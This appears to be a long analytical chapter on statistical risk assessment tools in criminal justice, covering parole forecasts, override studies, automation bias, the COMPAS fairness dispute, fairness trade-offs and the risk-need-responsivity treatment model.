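The most encouraging result comes from parole, where decisions depend more on risk than they do at sentencing. The Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole gave its members machine-learning forecasts of whether each prisoner was likely to be rearrested for a violent crime, rearrested for a nonviolent one, or not rearrested at all. The criminologist Richard Berk examined the effects in *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions and recidivism* (2017).

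Berk compared parole decisions made with and without a forecast. The forecasts had no apparent effect on the overall release rate, but they seemed to change which prisoners the parole board released. On balance, the evidence suggested that rearrests fell for both violent and nonviolent crimes. Forecasting the two separately probably helped, because a single score for "any rearrest" doesn't distinguish between them.

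Berk's parole board study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. For the release decisions, he relied on circumstances he considered close to random assignment. For the rearrests, he used a form of regression discontinuity, which depends on knowing the rule that determined which cases received the treatment and on modelling its effects correctly. He had also developed the forecasts himself, and studies by a tool's designer tend to report better results. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and one favourable study of a parole board does not overturn that conclusion. The study does suggest that a forecast is more useful to people whose main task is to judge risk.

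### The few judges who improve on an algorithm

If judges override a tool this often, it matters whether they pick the right cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper on bail. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" reports that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges would have done just as well by choosing at random which recommendations to reject. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer by the paper's measures.

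The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have. For example, a judge can ask whether a defendant has just started treatment for addiction, which a tool based on age and criminal record doesn't take into account. The weaker judges were more likely to overreact to striking events. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, since it is much easier to measure a judge's performance than to find the reasons for it.

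This partly supports the usual argument for discretion, that a person can see things a formula can't. All the judges had more information than the algorithm, but only about one in ten used it well enough to improve on the recommendations. To identify those judges, a court would have to record every override and compare it with what the defendant later did, over enough cases to separate skill from luck. It couldn't just ask the judges, because the others presumably think they are good at it too.

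Whether an override helps also depends on how good the recommendation was. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail too readily, so even rather careless overrides could help.

### Overrides by correctional staff

Probation and prison staff usually override a tool more formally than judges do. An officer completes the assessment, sees the risk band and then records a different one, normally with a reason. Both ratings stay on file, so researchers can compare their accuracy. For the two best-studied tools, the original band predicted better than the officer's replacement.

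The LS/CMI explicitly allows the assessor to override the risk level. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied more than 26,000 offenders in Ontario. Staff used the override more often for people convicted of sexual offences than for others, and they generally used it to raise the risk level. The changed ratings predicted reoffending less well than the original ones, particularly for the sexual offenders. In *Broken legs, clinical overrides, and recidivism risk* (2018), Guay and Parent examined overrides in Quebec and also found no improvement in prediction. If staff had been using the override only for real broken legs, in Meehl's sense, accuracy should have risen.

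The second is the PCRA, the tool for people under federal supervision in the United States. Federal officers override it in roughly one case in ten, almost always to a higher risk level. In *Risk Assessment Overrides: Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction* (2020), Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues found that the overrides moved many people into the highest supervision levels and made the classifications less accurate. The loss of accuracy was again greatest for people convicted of sexual offences.

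Some of these overrides stem from federal policy, which names groups for whom officers may depart from the score, including people convicted of sexual offences and people with severe mental illness. The policy exists because a new offence by someone in these groups could be serious. But the PCRA predicts rearrest in general, and people convicted of sexual offences often have a low rate of it. Moving them to the top of the ranking is bound to make it less accurate, even if it makes sense to supervise some of them closely. An agency worried about sexual reoffending would do better to add a tool that predicts it, such as Static-99R, than to change people's PCRA risk bands.

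Officers also have an incentive to override scores upwards. If an officer leaves a man in the low band and he then commits a serious crime, there may be an inquiry that names the officer. If the officer puts him in the high band for no good reason, the man has to attend more appointments, but nobody investigates. The extra appointments take up staff time that could have gone to someone more likely to reoffend.

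These studies may be a little unfair to the officers. If an officer raises someone's risk level and the closer supervision prevents an offence, the override looks like a mistake, as with the psychiatrists' predictions. But people under closer supervision are more likely to be caught when they break the law, which would make upward overrides look better than they were. Both effects are hard to measure. Still, an agency that believes its overrides are useful should be able to show it from its own records, and the published evidence so far suggests they are not.

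### Effects on detention and reoffending

*Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements, and Release* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2019) reviews 22 studies with about 1.4 million adults and adolescents. Taken at face value, the results are promising. When courts and agencies adopted a tool, the odds of a restrictive placement, such as detention or prison, were lower (odds ratio 0.63). If 40% of people had been detained before, this would mean about 30% afterwards. The fall was clearest among low-risk people.

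Reoffending also fell, with an odds ratio of 0.85. If 40% of people had reoffended before, about 36% would do so afterwards. An agency can always reduce detention by releasing more people, but it is difficult to do so without increasing crime. Here, detention and reoffending both seemed to fall.

However, when Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies with a high risk of bias, neither result was statistically significant, and they rated the strength of the evidence on placements as low. An agency that adopts a risk tool has often already decided to detain fewer people, and may change its policies, training and budget at the same time. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effects from the effects of these other changes. There was also too little research to show whether tools reduced or increased racial disparities in placements.

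Later work has not strengthened the case much. The Dane County trial, which was far better designed than most of the 22 studies, found almost no change in the use of cash bail, and the published Virginia study found no overall fall in incarceration. A tool can probably help an agency that already wants to divert low-risk people, because it shows staff whom to choose and gives them some protection from blame if a decision turns out badly. There is little reason to expect that giving judges a score will reduce detention by itself.

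### Automation bias

Critics of risk tools often worry that judges and officers will show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The best-known demonstration is a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and some followed its wrong advice even though the other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. People without the aid did better on those events.

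Most field evidence from criminal justice points towards too little reliance on scores, the opposite of automation bias. Dane County judges rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, Virginia judges used the scores less over time, and most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study would have done better if they had deferred more. We would not expect these results if automation bias were strong and general.

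But a high rate of overrides doesn't rule out deference. A judge may reject the tool whenever she feels strongly about a case and accept it without thought whenever she doesn't. The rate of agreement can't show whether Wisconsin judges or Dutch probation officers using OxRec are deferring either, because two assessors who look carefully at the same facts will also agree most of the time. Dane County judges matched the PSA in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they didn't, so nearly all of the agreement that might look like deference would have occurred without the score.

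Experimental evidence suggests that people find it hard to tell when to trust a score. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen showed online volunteers short descriptions of defendants, some with a risk assessment attached. The volunteers who saw the assessment still predicted less accurately than the assessment alone, and they were poor judges of both its accuracy and their own. They were not professionals, and they had nothing at stake beyond a small payment. But if people can't recognise a bad score, they will follow some bad scores and reject some good ones, so both automation bias and its opposite could appear in the same courtroom.

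The flight experiment also suggests a danger that people will stop looking for what the machine leaves out. An officer who sees a medium score may not ask whether the prisoner has been fighting or whether one of his convictions belongs to someone else. This failure would not show up as an override or a suspicious rate of agreement. It is most likely where staff are short of time, as they are in England when an oral report has to be ready within an hour.

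An agency could test fairly cheaply how its staff respond to scores. It could give them training cases in which a few scores are wrong because of an error in the record, and count how many notice. It could also ask officers to write down their own estimate before they see the score, which would show how much they change it afterwards and whether they change it in the right direction. Where the officer's estimate and the tool's differ widely, a second officer could review the case without knowing which estimate came from the tool.

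## Unequal errors between groups

A tool that ranks people equally well within each of two groups can still make errors that mostly harm one group. In the best-known dispute about this, the news organisation ProPublica reported in May 2016 that COMPAS's errors fell more heavily on Black defendants than on white ones. Northpointe, the tool's owner, now called Equivant, replied that a given score meant the same for both groups. Both claims can be true.

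### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated anyone who scored 5 or more (medium or high) as flagged. They searched public records for new arrests. The table uses the two-year counts in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

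| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders who were flagged (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders who were not flagged (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Unflagged people who reoffended | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive and false negative rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have been flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, emphasised the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, which was about six in ten in both groups. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well in both groups, putting 62.3% of pairs of Black defendants and 62.5% of pairs of white defendants in the right order.

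Northpointe's claim is only roughly true, because Black defendants reoffended more often at every risk level. If anything, the scores slightly understated their recorded reoffending.

ProPublica's data also contained an error, which Barenstein describes in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The reporters left out non-reoffenders whom they had followed for less than two years, but kept reoffenders with equally short follow-ups. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It had little effect on the false positive rate, which depends only on non-reoffenders, or on the false negative rate. But it inflated the shares of flagged people who reoffended. If the error rates stay the same, the corrected share for all defendants is about 52% instead of 61%.

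### Why the measures conflict

In a hypothetical example, a risk assessment tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 50% reoffend, and in group B, 30% do. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
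| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, the tool flags two non-reoffenders for every three reoffenders, so a flag is equally reliable in either group. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people of both kinds there. Because group A also has fewer non-reoffenders, each of them is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a non-reoffender in the other group.

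Alexandra Chouldechova stated the general rule in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If $b$ is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

For group A this gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40%. When two groups have different base rates, a tool with the same PPV and false negative rate in both must have different false positive rates. The only exception is a tool that flags only people who go on to reoffend, or misses all of them.

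The formula also shows how much of the gap in Broward County came from base rates. If COMPAS's PPV and false negative rate had matched its overall figures for both Black and white defendants, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26% respectively. That difference is roughly three-quarters of the gap ProPublica found.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three requirements: the scores are calibrated in each group, reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and so do non-reoffenders. No score can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

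A human judge whose imperfect predictions were equally reliable for both groups would also make unequal errors if the groups reoffended at different rates. In her 2018 study of Kentucky, Stevenson therefore argued that anyone troubled by unequal false positive rates should question restricting liberty on the basis of risk at all, not only the use of formulas.

Unequal false positive rates are therefore weak evidence that a formula is biased, but they still matter. If a county jails everyone the tool flags, people who would not have reoffended lose their liberty far more often in one group than in the other. If a flag instead leads to a place on a useful programme, the reoffenders the tool misses lose out, and in Broward County COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones. A judge also needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone. An agency can't meet all these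 demands at once, so it has to decide which matters most for each decision.

### Three sources of disparity

Groups may differ in how often they actually offend, partly because they differ in age. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants, and young people reoffend more. Even a tool that predicted offending perfectly would give such groups different average scores.

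A second source is biased records. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups commit a new crime, but police arrest 30 of them in one group and only 20 in the other. A tool that predicts arrests will give the groups average risks of 30% and 20%. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute relied on arrests, so neither could show how much of the difference in base rates reflected actual offending.

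There is good evidence that arrests for some offences are biased. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites estimates that Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. It also cites a meta-analysis which found that police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. The size of the bias probably varies by offence, because police have more discretion over whom to search for drugs than over whether to investigate a reported robbery. A tool that predicts arrest for any offence is therefore likely to be more distorted than one that predicts convictions for serious violence.

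The third source is proxies, which are facts that correlate with group membership. Risk tools do not usually include race, but leaving it out does not remove its effect. Suppose a tool adds a point for anyone under 25, and 40% of one group and 25% of another are under 25. Members of the first group will get the point more often, even though the tool does not use group membership. The same happens with past arrests, employment or any other fact that differs between the groups.

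Neighbourhood, which OxRec uses, is a more troubling proxy than age. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains why. If two men have three arrests each but one lives where police patrol heavily, his arrests probably represent fewer crimes, because a larger share of his crimes will have led to an arrest. He is therefore less likely than the other man to offend again but more likely to be arrested again, so a formula that predicts arrests will raise his score because of his address. Leaving out the neighbourhood would make the formula better at predicting crime, though worse at predicting arrests.

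Criminal history is harder to judge because it reflects both past conduct and past policing. Skeem and Lowenkamp studied about 34,000 people under federal supervision in 2016 and found that Black people had higher average PCRA scores, with criminal history accounting for 66% of the difference. They did not regard criminal history as a proxy for race and concluded that bias was unlikely to explain the gap. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai disagree because policing affects criminal history. Both views have merit, but an agency can't drop criminal history, which is among the best predictors available. The agency could instead give less weight to arrests that never led to a conviction, or to minor drug offences.

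Replacing past offences with dynamic factors might not help either. Researchers disagree about this, according to the 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues. Some find that static factors such as past offences are more closely correlated with race. Others worry that dynamic factors penalise minorities for poverty and fewer opportunities in education and work.

### Why ignoring sex can overstate women's risk

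Leaving a characteristic such as sex out of a risk tool can itself be unfair if people with the same record reoffend at different rates depending on that characteristic. Suppose that 50% of men with a certain age and record reoffend, but only 35% of women. If four-fifths of the people whose data was used to build the tool are men, a formula that ignores sex will give everyone of that age and record a risk of 47%. This is about right for the men but 12 points too high for the women.

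COMPAS overstated women's risk relative to men's in Broward County. Among people rated high risk, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, which the county did not use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Skeem and colleagues (2016), who also found that treating women like men can overstate women's risk. OGRS4/G includes gender, which should largely avoid the problem, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write as if risk tools never include it.

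The same reasoning could justify including race. Since Black defendants in Broward County reoffended more often at each risk level, adding race to COMPAS would probably have raised their scores. This would have improved calibration against arrests, but it would also have widened the gap in false positive rates and treated any excess policing as extra risk. Police may also be readier to arrest men than women, so correcting for sex could raise the same problem. But when a court is about to detain a woman because of a score known to be too high for women, the case for correcting it is strong.

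### Accuracy and placements by race

Researchers were late to study whether risk tools predict equally well for different racial groups. In 2013 Desmarais and Singh examined 19 American tools, and according to ProPublica, Desmarais could find no substantial set of studies on racial bias. More studies have followed, but most compare Black and white Americans. In *Ewert v. Canada*, the Supreme Court of Canada considered the lack of evidence on how well such tools predict for Indigenous prisoners.

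The available studies suggest that tools often rank people about equally well within each group while giving minorities higher scores. Northpointe's own study of COMPAS found that it ranked 69% of pairs correctly for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants. A 2013 study of the Level of Service tools found higher scores among ethnic minorities, more consistently in the United States than in Canada. The Canadian researchers who conducted it suggested that bias in the justice system might distort measures of reoffending. Error rates can also differ. In a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme, Whiteacre found that the LSI-R wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men and 25% of Hispanic men.

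Higher risk scores don't necessarily lead to more detention, since judges often ignore them. To measure a tool's effect on detention, researchers have to compare placements before and after an agency adopts it. Only six of the 22 studies that Viljoen and colleagues reviewed made this comparison for minority groups, and all six concerned detention before trial. In five of them, detention of minorities fell after agencies adopted the tool.

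Detention usually fell for white people too, so the gap between groups could still grow. A report on 164 American sites in a youth detention programme found that detention fell by 44% for young people of colour and by 59% for white youths. In Multnomah County, Oregon, detention fell more for Black youths than for white youths. The designers there had tried to avoid racial bias, for example by having staff ask whether a young person had a responsible adult at home rather than whether the family was intact.

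Viljoen and colleagues rated five of the six studies as having a serious risk of bias. Four of the five evaluated sites that were also introducing alternatives to detention, which could have caused the changes. The sixth was Stevenson's study of Kentucky. Before the state required judges to consider a risk assessment, white defendants were two percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be released without having to pay. Afterwards they were ten points more likely. The gap grew partly because rural judges responded more to the law than urban judges did, and it halved once Stevenson accounted for gender, age and current charge. Because the results were mixed and most of the studies were weak, Viljoen and colleagues could not reach a conclusion on racial disparities.

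### Disparities without a tool

Courts that do not use risk scores also treat groups unequally. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied New York City, where judges released white defendants at a higher rate than Black defendants. They used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how each group would have behaved if released. When they compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about two-thirds of the gap in release rates remained.

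Judges also use proxies. Age was an important factor for the magistrates in Harris County, and a magistrate who is harsh on young defendants will detain more people from a group that is younger on average. But nobody can inspect the weight she gives to age as they can with a published formula.

A formula might even reduce the disparity. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of bail in New York, the model could lower both the number of people in jail and the racial disparities among them, as Manchanda and colleagues note. The simulation doesn't show what would happen if judges saw the scores but still made the decisions, because they could override the scores more often for one group, as Albright found in Kentucky. But disparity in a tool's errors is not enough reason to abandon it, and an agency should compare the tool with what its staff do now.

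### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a separate threshold for each group. To bring group A's false positive rate down from 40% to 17%, the agency would have to stop flagging 114 of the 200 people it wrongly flags in that group. If half of the people nearest the threshold reoffend, it would also stop flagging 114 reoffenders. The tool would catch 186 of group A's 500 reoffenders instead of 300. Flags would also be less accurate in group B, where 60% of flagged people would reoffend, compared with 68% in group A. Two people with the same predicted risk could be treated differently because of their race, which may be unlawful in the United States.

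The agency could instead equalise the rates by lowering the threshold for group B. This would wrongly flag another 160 people without helping anyone in group A, so equal error rates are a poor goal in themselves.

Improving the tool often has fewer drawbacks. An agency can remove an input such as neighbourhood, which may not reduce real accuracy, or predict convictions for violence instead of any arrest. Convictions for violence are rarer, however, so the formula has fewer cases to learn from. The agency can also compare several formulas. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that a given prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, some with less unequal effects than others. Choosing the least unequal of these takes only the effort of looking, although Chouldechova's equation still limits how equal the errors can be.

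Changing what happens to flagged people may do more good than changing the formula. Unequal error rates matter much less if a flag leads to a reminder about a court date than if it leads to jail.

### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

Developers can also adjust a model during training so that its results differ less between groups. Critics object that this makes predictions less accurate and so puts the public at risk. In their August 2026 article, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that critics overstate the problem. If arrests are a biased record of offending, a model that predicts arrests less accurately may predict offending just as well, or better.

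The principle is sound. In the example where 40 of every 100 people in each group offended but police arrested 30 in one group and 20 in the other, a model that gave both groups the same average score would reflect actual offending more accurately, although it would fit the arrest data less well. But if the two groups offended at different rates, the same adjustment could overcorrect. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have no data on undetected offences, so they can't tell which is the case for COMPAS.

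Their own results include some large drawbacks. They trained models on the COMPAS data and made two kinds of adjustment, one meant to flag Black and other defendants at the same rate and the other to equalise error rates. They then checked the predictions for 1,244 people. The article defines "false positive" in two opposite ways. The table uses the only one that fits the counts, in which a false positive is a reoffender rated low risk. Under that definition, 441 people (35%) reoffended, which is close to Barenstein's corrected rate. The other definition implies 65%.

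| | Reoffenders flagged (of 441) | Non-reoffenders flagged (of 803) |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjusting for equal flagging rates | 210 | 90 |
| After | 20 | 3 |
| Before adjusting for equal error rates | 290 | 141 |
| After | 180 | 39 |

The model with equal flagging rates achieved them by flagging almost nobody (14 of 621 Black people and 9 of 623 others). It missed 421 of the 441 reoffenders, so it would be useless to a court that wants to assess risk. Biased arrests of Black people can't fully explain the misses, because the model also missed 171 of the 179 reoffenders who were not Black.

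The adjustment for equal error rates is more promising. The share of innocent people flagged fell from 27% to 8% for Black defendants and from 10% to 3% for others, so the gap shrank from about 17 percentage points to 5. Overall accuracy hardly changed. But the model flagged half as many people, and an agency might get much of the same benefit by raising the threshold for everyone.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim that race itself raises COMPAS scores, by 12% to 19% among people who are otherwise alike. They say they controlled for criminal history, but their published list of variables contains no past arrests or convictions, so some or all of the gap could come from differences in criminal records.

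They also report that a standard model trained on the COMPAS ratings increased the racial disparity in them by about 21%. This may be partly because the model had to label each person as high risk or not. If COMPAS rates 55% of people with certain characteristics as high risk, a model that has to choose one label for all of them will choose "high". A tool that reports a percentage would not exaggerate the difference in this way.

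The article is right that accuracy in predicting arrests is the wrong test of a fairness remedy, but it does not show that remedies have no drawbacks. The adjustment for equal error rates flagged 102 fewer innocent people and missed 110 more reoffenders. Many people would accept that trade-off if a flag meant months in jail for a minor charge, but fewer would if the missed offences were violent. An agency should publish counts like these, by group and type of offence, before it chooses a model.

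## Using assessment to choose treatment

Errors in a risk score do less harm when a high score leads to treatment instead of confinement, provided the treatment works and reaches people it can help. Most correctional services plan treatment with the risk-need-responsivity (RNR) model, which the Canadian psychologists Andrews, Bonta and Hoge set out in 1990. Before then, according to *Fetal alcohol spectrum disorder and Risk-Need-Responsivity Model*, probation and parole officers decided how often to see people based on their offences. Two burglars would have had the same number of appointments even if one was much more likely to reoffend.

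### The three principles

Under the risk principle, people at higher risk should get more treatment, and people at low risk should get little or none.

The need principle concerns what to treat. Andrews and Bonta list eight main factors behind offending: criminal history, an antisocial personality pattern, attitudes that favour crime, friends who commit crime, family or marital problems, leisure, school or work, and substance abuse. Criminal history is static, which leaves seven possible targets. The model has traditionally treated mental illness and trauma as non-criminogenic, but *From risky individuals to risky systems*, a December 2025 article, points out that they sometimes influence reoffending.

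Responsivity concerns how to treat people. General responsivity means using cognitive-behavioural methods and building a good working relationship between staff and participants. These methods teach people to notice the thinking that leads them to offend and to practise other responses. Specific responsivity means adapting the programme to the individual. For example, a course full of written exercises won't suit someone who can't read well.

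### From assessment to plan

Suppose the 24-year-old man serving four years for robbery has a high risk score and the rest of his assessment shows the invented findings below.

| Assessment | Plan | Reassessment after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three earlier convictions | None | No change |
| Thinks robbing drug dealers is harmless | Long cognitive-behavioural course | Finished it; officer rates his attitudes as better |
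| Uses cocaine most weekends | Drug treatment | Negative tests in prison |
| Close friends commit robberies | Practise refusing them; look for housing in another town | Unknown until release |
| Has never had a steady job | Forklift training | Qualified |
| Reads poorly | Spoken exercises on the course | Attended almost every session |
| Depressed | Prison doctor | Improving |

For example, a man convicted of robbery might also read poorly and have depression. His risk score determines how long his course lasts, and his needs determine what it covers. His poor reading affects only how staff teach him. His depression needs treatment whether or not it is related to the robbery.

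A prisoner's reassessment should change his treatment plan. If he used cocaine, his negative tests in prison are weak evidence of what he will do when it is easy to buy, so his officer might book him a drug clinic appointment for the day of his release. A score calculated from his convictions would barely change, however well he had done. His attitude rating can improve, but that may be because he has learned what the officer wants to hear. Ratings also tend to improve on their own when the first assessment took place at an unusually bad time.

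### How well treatment works

Reviews generally find that treatment reduces reoffending, though probably not by much. In *A meta-evaluative synthesis of the effects of custodial and community-based offender rehabilitation*, Koehler and Lösel (2025) combined 53 meta-analyses and found positive overall effects both in custody and in the community.

*Significantly off target*, a defence of the RNR model by McGuire, Seto and colleagues, cites a 2007 meta-analysis of 58 studies of cognitive-behavioural programmes. If 40% of untreated people reoffended, the average effect would reduce that to about 30% among treated people, and programmes with the best features would reduce it to 19%. The 19 randomised studies gave similar results to the others.

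Prison trials have had less impressive results. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 randomised trials, 19 of them American. The overall odds ratio was 0.72, which would lower a 40% reoffending rate to about 32%. But small trials tend to exaggerate effects, partly because researchers are less likely to publish a small trial that found nothing. Among trials with at least 50 people in the treatment group, the odds ratio was 0.87, which would lower the rate from 40% to 37%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 31% to 43%, so the larger trials are consistent with a useful benefit or with none.

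Therapeutic communities, in which prisoners live together and take part in one another's treatment, did better (odds ratio 0.64), but the result comes from only two trials, both of which also offered voluntary help after release.

*Are risk-need-responsivity principles golden* (2024) combined 25 studies of randomised trials of community programmes and found that full participation significantly reduced reoffending. People who complete a programme are often more motivated than those who drop out, so results for full participants may overstate its effect.

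### The dispute over the RNR evidence

Treatment could work even if the RNR model is wrong about whom to treat or how. Fazel, Hurton and colleagues (2024) reviewed 26 meta-analyses relevant to whether the model is right in *An updated evidence synthesis on the Risk-Need-Responsivity (RNR) model*. In the independent reviews they pooled, programmes that followed general responsivity had an odds ratio of 1.4 in favour of treatment, equivalent to a fall in reoffending from 40% to 32%. One independent review of programmes aimed at criminogenic needs reported an odds ratio of 1.6, equivalent to a fall from 40% to 29%.

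Fazel and colleagues nevertheless called the evidence mostly low in quality and advised against introducing RNR in new jurisdictions. Their main objections are these:

- The model's developers and their colleagues carried out much of the research and reported the largest effects. Some have held rights in the tools that agencies buy to apply it, which their articles consistently failed to disclose.
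- Few of the underlying studies are randomised. Where people choose to join a programme, those who join may already be readier to change.
- Most of the support comes from comparing one study with another. If programmes that follow the model do better, the reason may be that they ran in different countries, lasted longer or treated different people.
- Researchers often labelled everyone in a study as high or low risk, instead of comparing high-risk and low-risk people on the same programme.

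McGuire and colleagues reply that all 32 average effects in the review's charts favour the model, and that 24 of them are statistically significant. This count overstates the support for the model, because many of the meta-analyses cover the same studies. McGuire and colleagues' argument about the need principle is better. Fazel and colleagues tested the principle partly by measuring how well certain tools predict reoffending, including Static-99R, which has only static factors. An AUC for such a tool can't show whether treating needs reduces reoffending.

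The quality ratings may also be too harsh. Fazel and colleagues gave a meta-analysis zero for any item it did not report, so poor reporting can lower a rating even when the research was sound. Their test of the risk principle is also odd. They describe it as comparing treated high-risk people with low-risk people who received little or no treatment, but the principle is only that treatment *helps* high-risk people more, not that they will end up less likely to reoffend than low-risk people.

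Both sides have some stake in the research they are judging. Friedrich Lösel, one of McGuire's co-authors, co-wrote a meta-analysis that Fazel and colleagues criticise, and Fazel's team included its own earlier reviews in the evidence. But they agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests, since McGuire and colleagues accept that there are too few randomised trials and too many dropouts. The evidence supports using cognitive-behavioural programmes, with modest expectations, but is much weaker on whether matching people to programmes by risk and need adds anything. The matching should therefore be tested, but a new probation service could reasonably use it in the meantime, since it has to allocate its places somehow.

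### Treating low-risk people

Low-risk people have little to gain from treatment meant to prevent reoffending. If a programme cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, it prevents ten out of 100 people with a 40% risk from reoffending, but only one out of 100 with a 4% risk. The risk principle would therefore make sense even if treatment reduced everyone's risk by the same proportion.

Supporters of the model go further and warn that intensive programmes can make low-risk people worse. *Treatment of individuals incarcerated for sexual offenses in the German prison system*, a review from November 2025, says that excessive treatment can be counterproductive for them, and *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* advises against giving them intensive programmes. This is probably because a man with a job and law-abiding friends may have to miss work for a course where he spends several hours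 a week with people who have long criminal records.

The size of this harm is hard to establish without a randomised trial. Officers may send a low-risk man on an intensive course because something about him worries them, and he may then reoffend for that reason rather than because of the course. But the agency can act without knowing how large the harm is. If treating 100 low-risk people would prevent at most one from reoffending, even a small chance of harm is enough reason to give the places to others.

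However, a low score doesn't mean that a person needs no help. A low-risk man who is addicted to heroin, for example, still needs a doctor. Some psychiatrists worry that services will withdraw care from people whom a tool rates as low risk.

### Risk of reoffending and benefit from treatment

An agency with too few treatment places needs to know how much treatment would change each person's likelihood of reoffending, which a risk score doesn't measure.

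Take two invented men, Adam and Brian, who each have a 40% risk. A certain programme would lower Adam's risk to 25% and leave Brian's at 40%. The benefit of the programme to each man is

$$\text{benefit} = P(\text{reoffends without it}) - P(\text{reoffends with it})$$

which is 15 percentage points for Adam and zero for Brian. Their scores are the same, so nobody could tell from the scores that the place should go to Adam.

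Choosing the people with the highest scores can also waste places. The table shows four invented groups of 100 people.

| | Reoffend without the programme | Reoffend with it | Reoffenders prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Group 2 (like Adam) | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Group 3 (like Brian) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Group 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

If an agency with 100 places selected people by risk alone, it would fill the places from group 1 and stop four people from reoffending. If it knew who would benefit, it would choose group 2 and stop 15. Risk still matters because it limits what a programme can achieve. In group 4, for example, no treatment could stop more than ten people from reoffending.

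A risk score may not accurately measure a person's risk of reoffending without treatment. Developers set its weights using data on past offenders, some of whom had been on treatment programmes. If high-risk people in that sample usually got effective treatment, the score will underestimate how often similar people reoffend without it.

### Who benefits from which programme

A programme's benefit to an offender is harder to estimate than the offender's risk because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the programme. Researchers need to record the characteristics of many people, randomly assign who takes the programme, and then check whether it made more difference to some than to others.

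The average result of a trial doesn't show this. If half of the participants are like Adam and half are like Brian, reoffending will fall from 40% to 32.5%. That is an odds ratio of 0.72, the same as the average that Beaudry and colleagues found across all 29 prison trials. A programme that lowered everybody's risk by 7.5 points would give the same result. With that programme, it wouldn't matter which of the men got the place, but with the first, half of the places would be wasted.

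Most of the prison trials were too small to tell these possibilities apart. A trial needs about 1,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reoffending from 40% to 32.5%. The 29 trials had reoffending data for an average of about 225 people each, and only nine had 100 or more in the treatment group. If researchers split a trial into halves, such as younger and older people, the margin of error for the difference in benefit between the halves is about twice that for the average effect.

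Meta-analyses can look for patterns across trials. *Are risk-need-responsivity principles golden* found that the effect of community programmes varied with participants' age. Landenberger and Lipsey found in 2005 that cognitive-behavioural programmes had larger effects in studies whose participants were at higher risk, which McGuire and colleagues call strong support for the risk principle. Beaudry and colleagues found that the effect of prison programmes did not vary significantly with sex, age, type of programme or any of the other characteristics they tested.

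These results describe studies and may not apply to individuals. For example, programmes for older people might do better because they tend to be better funded. If so, an older man moved to a programme for the young would get no special benefit from his age. The patterns are useful for deciding what to test next, but an officer can't use them to decide whether Adam or Brian should have the place.

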